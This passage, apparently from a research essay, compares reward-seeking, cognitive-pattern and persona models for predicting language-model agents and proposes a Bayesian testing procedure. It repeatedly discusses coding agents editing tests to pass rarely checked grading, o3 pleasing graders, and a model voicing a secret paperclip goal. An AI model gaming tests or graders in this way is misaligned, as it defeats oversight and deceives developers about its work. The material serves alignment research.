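The models could clearly write better or worse, so the task was sensitive enough to show a change, but the offers didn't improve their work. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But they wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so they didn't ignore the offers altogether. A reward-based model that took the fitted utilities as the agent's reward would have wrongly predicted more effort for better outcomes on these tasks. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models.

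### Fitting the goal and the mistakes together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts go further towards meeting the objections to inverse reinforcement learning by jointly estimating what a model values and how it makes decisions. The utility function has weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. Five further parameters describe how reliably the model picks better actions, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how much it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random.

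A calculation shows why they need both parts. In one of their games, a player can contribute tokens to a common project. Suppose each token returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner. A selfish player who looks only one step ahead contributes nothing, because they would lose 0.4 on each token. But if the partner copies the player's previous contribution, each token also earns the player 0.8 in the next round, so a selfish player who plans ahead contributes in every round except the last. An observer who assumed that players look only one step ahead would mistake this for generosity. The observer can tell the two apart in the last round, when only a player who cares about the partner (or one who chooses badly) still contributes.

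Abels and colleagues collected choices from three language models in three such games, with instructions that gave the models different priorities. They also gave the models 15 tests of economic preferences, ten established and five designed for the study. The test results did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but what the researchers inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. A trivial fit can't provide such evidence, though all three games involve similar trade-offs and their rules state how the partner will behave.

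### Measures of goal-directedness

Before asking which goal an agent has, we might ask to what extent it behaves as if it had one. Arghal and colleagues describe two measures of this. One, by MacDermott and others, scores an agent by how well a utility function predicts its behavior. A reward of zero everywhere would score badly because it is compatible with every action and so predicts none. A reward for whatever the agent does would score perfectly on recorded behavior, so we would also need to test predictions in new situations. The other measure, by Everitt and others, accounts for the agent's abilities, since an agent that fails to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability. In language models, this measure gave different results from performance alone.

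Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in grid worlds where it had to move to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. The researchers also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of the grid, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Comparing moves with the map helps to separate goals from abilities, because a move in the wrong direction may still lead towards the goal's location on the agent's internal map.

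When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time.

An observer who fitted a reward function to these runs would probably give the key some reward of its own. The model may instead have learned from its training text that keys tend to be useful, and so have treated a means as an end. Moving the key further from the path would help to distinguish these two explanations. If the key has a fixed reward, the model should make detours only up to a certain length, and that limit should be the same in grids it hasn't seen.

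## Choosing between a reward-based model and other descriptions

Either a fixed reward or a habit learned from text could explain the useless key, but only the first explanation needs a reward function. Researchers also disagree about which kind of explanation suits agents in general.

### Reward as the whole explanation

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the boldest claim for reward in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Richard Sutton, a co-author, had earlier proposed that a reward can express any goal. The newer hypothesis adds that pursuing a reward can produce the abilities associated with intelligence.

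Their example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To earn it, the robot has to recognise dirty utensils (perception), handle them (motor control), remember where they are (memory), predict messes from conversation (language) and encourage children to make fewer of them (social intelligence). The usual approach gives each ability its own objective, such as next-word prediction for language. According to course slides from McGill University, that approach has led to great progress in separate specialisms, but combining them has been very difficult.

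Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. This would take little language or social skill, so the reward doesn't guarantee those abilities. The designer can build constraints into the reward, but then a person has supplied part of the intelligence, and may have to do so again when a toddler or a parakeet joins the household.

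Glukhov also asks where the trade-offs within a reward come from. Suppose an organism repeats a signal $N$ times to reduce errors, and its best choice of $N$ maximises $-\alpha f^N - \beta N$, where $f$ is the chance of an error in one transmission, $\alpha$ is the penalty for an error and $\beta$ is the penalty for each repetition. With $f = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the best $N$ is 2 if $\alpha$ is 100 and 3 if $\alpha$ is 1,000. The principle of reward maximisation doesn't determine $\alpha$ or $\beta$. *Scalar reward is not enough*, another response to the paper, comes from work on agents that learn from vector rewards, which can keep such quantities separate.

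A defender can accept that evolution or a designer fixes the trade-offs and apply the hypothesis to what happens afterwards, but then it is hard to see what the hypothesis rules out. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that the main support for it is that it fits solutions already observed. Language models aren't a clean test, because they learn much from pretraining without any reward.

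Even if reward is enough to produce intelligence, we can't infer from this what an intelligent system will pursue. Trained with a reward for reaching the coin, the CoinRun agents learned to avoid obstacles but then ran past the coin.

### Keeping the framework and changing its parts

Abel and colleagues consider reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete paradigm for the science of intelligent agents, because it addresses the whole problem of a goal-directed agent in an uncertain world. They want researchers to drop two habits: modelling environments rather than agents, and treating learning as a search for a solution. They would keep the reward hypothesis but pay attention to the conditions under which it holds. MDPs, solvable tasks and reward signals would become special cases within a broader study of agents.

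Abel defended this position in a talk in March 2026. Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* that Abel compared agency today with computation before Turing, when people used the word "computation" without a precise definition. Abel also showed one possible model of an agent, with a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating them and a policy that maps them to actions.

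A model like this can lead to a different prediction. When the bug example included easy and hard bugs, the optimal policy under a 10 per cent check rate was to attempt one repair and, if it failed, edit the test. An agent with only one internal state can't follow that policy because it can't record that the first attempt failed.

The position is hard to refute, partly because it is a research programme and not yet a model. Hadi considers its least developed part to be adaptation, the proposed replacement for finding a solution. It isn't clear what the agent should adapt to, over what timescale, or whether its behavior or its internal representations should change.

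The broader the definition of reinforcement learning, the less we learn from hearing that something is an example of it. A commenter on *we need a field of reward function design* makes this point about the brain. If reinforcement learning means the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name, the brain doesn't use it. But the term can cover anything that resembles Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that actions with satisfying results become more common. Experiments can test particular models within a framework this broad, but they can hardly test the framework as a whole.

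### Patterns and characters

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that the language researchers now use for LLMs is probably holding back alignment science. A better language would probably correspond more closely to how training works. Betley judges a language by whether it helps people understand, predict and align the models.

The proposal describes behavior in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that, in the behavioral selection model, gain or lose influence during training. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the agent's actions depend on it. One pattern in a coding agent might be "after two failures, open the test file". If disabling it reduced test editing from 20 to 5 per cent of runs, the pattern would account for 15 of the 20 percentage points.

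Describing agents in terms of cognitive patterns suits policy-gradient training, which strengthens computations whether or not they represent a goal. It also answers Glukhov's complaint that reinforcement learning revives behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior by stimuli and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had argued that their approach differs from behaviorism because their agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov objects that behaviorists never denied internal states but gave them a secondary role. Descriptions in terms of cognitive patterns start with internal states. The drawback is that a long enough list of patterns can describe any behavior. A reward function is more compact and applies to situations nobody has listed.

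Anthropic's persona selection model starts from pretraining instead. To continue a story in which David must decide whether to give Linda a good reference, a network has to model what both of them want. Anthropic compares the pretrained network to an author and calls the characters it learns to simulate "personas". Later training selects and refines one persona, the assistant. We can then predict the assistant's behavior by asking what such a character would do.

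*What secret goals does Claude think it has?* discusses a case where this helps. In one sample of its reasoning, Claude expressed a secret goal of making large quantities of paperclips. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged this goal, and a forecast based only on training rewards would have missed it. However, stories about AI takeover often feature the goal, so a network that has to invent a secret goal for an AI character might well choose it.

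But a forecast based only on pretraining would not predict that the grader gap grew during o3's reinforcement learning. A defender could say that the training selected a character more eager to please graders. To make that a prediction, the defender would have to say beforehand which training selects which character.

*from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* treats personas as a good first approximation and focuses on the motives behind them. Because different motives can produce the same ordinary behavior, the post calls for evidence from inside the network and for interventions where rival explanations predict different results. One proposal, inverse constitution learning, would reconstruct a model's priorities, including which values override others, from its behavior, explanations and internal activity. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but it infers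 a structured set of priorities instead of a reward function.

The descriptions can overlap, since a character can want reward and a cognitive pattern can be aimed at getting it. But a forecaster would ask different questions under each description, for example about a coding agent that has just learned that nobody will grade its work.

| Description | What the forecaster needs to know | Prediction for the ungraded run |
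|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | What the agent believes about its graders | It stops doing things only to please the grader |
| Cognitive patterns | Which computations training strengthened, and what triggers them | It changes only if the news triggers different patterns |
| Persona | Which character the network is simulating | A conscientious character works as usual |

Descriptions based on goals may become more accurate as agents improve. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that an agent can finish long tasks in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to its target after each setback. Returning to a target in this way is what wanting something means in a behavioral sense. An experimenter could test for it by repeatedly blocking the agent's route and checking whether it finds another way to the same result. Even if the agent always does, its target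 could be the user's request rather than reward.

### What reward would be in a mind

Even where a reward-based model predicts well, we can ask whether anything in the agent corresponds to the reward. De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks this about people and animals in *Evidentialism about Reward*. In the standard theory, reward is both the signal that updates the agent's estimates and what the agent tries to obtain.

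Temporal-difference learning, a standard algorithm, shows the first role. After each step, it changes the estimated value $V(s)$ in proportion to an error which, without discounting, is

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. If both value estimates start at zero, the error $\delta$ is 1, and the estimated value of the sound rises. Neuroscientists have linked dopamine activity to this error.

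One view, nativism, identifies reward with innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. These signals are simple enough to drive learning. But if they are also what a person aims for, science and love are only means to more signals, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. Another view identifies reward with achieving the goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing her children flourish. Its proponents then have to explain how she acquired those goals, because learning them seems to require an existing target.

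De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles by treating a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, just as a signal from the retina is evidence about distance. This view is called evidentialism, but it is unrelated to evidential decision theory. Formally, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step, and the agent receives an observation $o$ instead of the true reward. Temporal-difference learning still finds the correct values in simple settings if $o$ is right on average, but not if $o$ is systematically misleading, as when healthy eating is what matters but sugar produces the signal. An agent that knows a signal is artificial can discount it, as we do with an optical illusion.

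The proposal fits the two roles better than either alternative, but the behavioral evidence for it is less decisive. In one example, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. De Font-Reaulx explains this as reasoning that directly revises an estimate of basic value. A nativist could answer that the label changed the person's forecast of later signals, such as feeling unwell. Also, unless we can identify basic value independently of the person's choices, we can adjust it to fit any choice.

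For language models, developers compute the update signal themselves, so only the target is in doubt.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose we predict that a coding agent will stop editing tests once its developer checks one run in ten, but it keeps editing them. To make the prediction, we assumed that the agent maximises reward, that our model has the right states and rewards, that the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and that it knows about the checks. At least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the failed prediction alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Abel drew on it in his talk, and the title of *Three Dogmas* is an homage to Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism".

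When a prediction fails, we usually blame the assumption we trusted least. Suppose we were 90 per cent confident that the agent maximises reward and, independently, 60 per cent confident that it knew about the checks. If both are true, it stops editing with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.5. If it keeps editing, then by Bayes' theorem our confidence in reward maximisation falls only to 81 per cent, but our confidence that it knew about the checks falls to 22 per cent. We would probably keep the theory and conclude that the agent didn't know. If we then established that it did know, our confidence in reward maximisation would drop to 47 per cent. Independently checking a supporting assumption can therefore lower our confidence in the theory more than the original failed prediction did.

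We could also try to save the prediction by changing the discount factor. In the original two-state example, editing is worth 9 when the developer checks one run in ten, and always repairing is worth $5/(1-0.5\gamma)$. Repairing is therefore worth 9.09 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 8.70 at $\gamma = 0.85$, so lowering $\gamma$ to 0.85 makes editing optimal and the model fits again.

The repaired model makes two new predictions. The agent should stop editing once the check rate passes 13 per cent, and in other tasks it should prefer 8 points now to 10 points two steps later, whereas an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait. If both predictions hold, we have learned something about the agent. If the agent is still editing at 15 per cent and we lower $\gamma$ again, the model is losing predictive content, because with $\gamma$ free to vary it can fit any switching point from 0 to 50 per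 cent. If the reward is also free to vary, the model can fit any behaviour, for example by rewarding the agent for whatever it already does.

Astronomers have made the same kind of repair with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position, where observers found Neptune in 1846. He also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could confirm that it existed. The anomaly was due to an error in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's theory replaced.

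A repair to a reward-based model is legitimate if we can test it on something other than the failure that prompted it. For example, a model may wrongly predict that an animal will work as hard for food after a meal as before it. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that the reinforcement learning framework needs extending because the primary reward from food depends on the animal's internal state. An experimenter can measure that state, or change it by feeding the animal, so adding it to the model is a legitimate repair.

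Glukhov gives an example where this is harder. The typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. We can still describe her as maximising reward if we count a "calling" and "personal fulfillment" as part of it. But if our only evidence of a calling is that she started a company, we can't use the calling to explain why she started the company.

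Some repairs to a reward-based model may or may not be justified. In the discussion after Abel's talk, Michael DeWeese defended reward by arguing that brains seem to have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for very different experiences. Apparent violations of the axioms might come from shortcuts that limited brains use. This explanation becomes testable once someone specifies the shortcuts and predicts which violations they cause. Hadi mentions research by Anne Collins that traces people's departures from reinforcement-learning predictions to limited working memory. Experimenters can test that explanation by varying how much people have to remember.

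### A testing procedure

The following procedure makes it harder to adjust a model to fit the results after seeing them. It is illustrated with a coding agent whose training rewarded thorough code comments.

1. Name the use. Here we want to predict whether the trained agent's work will change when its grader changes. A model that fails at this might still be good enough for setting tasks.
2. List the assumptions that this use needs, and check separately as many as possible. The agent must know about the new grader and be able to produce what it rewards. We can check both by asking the agent what the grader wants and by instructing it to write fewer comments.
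3. Find a case where a rival model predicts something different. If the agent comments from habit, it should continue after the grader starts to reward brevity. Write down a probability for each model, and decide what will count as a shift, before looking at any results.
4. Intervene. Teach copies of the agent about the new grader and keep everything else the same. Logs from training won't settle the matter, because both models predict thorough comments there.
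5. Report the error, meaning the gap between the predicted and observed rates, and the range of agents, tasks and graders tested. Using the model outside that range is extrapolation.

Suppose the reward-based model gives a 0.8 chance that a copy will shift to fewer comments, and the habit model gives 0.1. The experimenters train five copies independently, and four of them shift. The ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to this result is

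$$\frac{5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2}{5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.4096}{0.00045} \approx 910.$$

The evidence therefore favors the reward-based model by about 910 to 1. Other results would have had very different weights.

| Copies that shift | Probability under the reward-based model | Probability under the habit model | Evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.59 | Habit, 1,845 to 1 |
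| 1 | 0.006 | 0.33 | Habit, 51 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Habit, 1.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | Reward, 25 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.0005 | Reward, 910 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.00001 | Reward, 32,768 to 1 |

The ratio is not the probability that the reward-based model is right. Someone who began by favoring habit at 100 to 1 would now favor reward at only about 9 to 1. The result also doesn't show that 0.8 was an accurate prediction, because a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28 to 99 per cent. The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If five answers from a single copy all shift because they share the same finetuning, they may provide little more evidence than one trial, and one trial would favor reward by 8 to 1.

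A bigger problem is that a third model may explain the result equally well. The agent may be a conscientious assistant that takes the grader's criteria as evidence of what its developers want. Suppose this persona model also gives a 0.8 chance of a shift. If we began with equal confidence in all three models, we should now give the reward-based and persona models just under 50 per cent each, and habit about 0.05 per cent. The experiment has all but eliminated habit, but it hasn't shown that the agent seeks reward. Repeating it wouldn't help, because the two remaining models make the same prediction.

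We need a different intervention, such as teaching new copies that the grader rewards brevity but the developers want thorough comments. Suppose the reward-based model still gives a 0.8 chance of a shift and the persona model now gives 0.1. If only one of five copies shifts, that result is 51 times as likely under the persona model as under the reward-based model. The contrast between graders and other parties in the o3 experiments served a similar purpose.

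The third model may also fit because of the environment. Glukhov cites simulated markets in which traders with "zero intelligence" produce believable behavior, and attributes the complexity of that behavior to the market's rules. So a model of clever, profit-maximising traders could fit market data well even if the real traders were neither clever nor profit-maximising.

### Whether the testing is worth the effort

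Defenders of finite MDPs argue that a simple model can yield insight long before anyone has a realistic one. Even Abel and colleagues find it understandable that the field built on Markov models, because efficient algorithms came with them. Carnot's ideal heat engine, one of their examples, also supports the argument, since it launched decades of progress although no real engine matches it. An ideal engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin turns 40 per cent of its heat into work, an upper limit that real engines between those temperatures fall short of. An optimal policy similarly sets an upper limit on the return in a given MDP, and a trained agent may fall well short of it or reach it by an unexpected route.

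Another objection is that every model is false, so finding another false assumption teaches us little. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* answers this well with the example of a street map, which leaves out almost everything about a city but still gives reliable answers about distances and routes. It is more useful to ask which answers remain reliable without the missing detail. Astronomers can treat stars as points when the stars are far from each other, but not when one star's gravity is tearing another apart. *Reducing Agents* describes the idea of an agent as an abstraction that makes predictions quicker, and asks where it fails.

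The most practical objection is that work on foundations may not change what engineers do. In an abstract for the ARLET workshop, Andrew Wagenmaker acknowledges that it is often unclear how the mature theory of reinforcement learning can affect practice, especially in robotics, though his talk was about how it can. The objection is sound when every plausible model of an agent leads to the same decision. A developer who will run hidden tests on every submission anyway doesn't need to know why the agent might edit the visible ones. But if the developer wants to stop checking the agent because it has behaved well under grading, the reason for that good behavior matters, since a conscientious assistant would keep behaving well and a reward-seeker might not.
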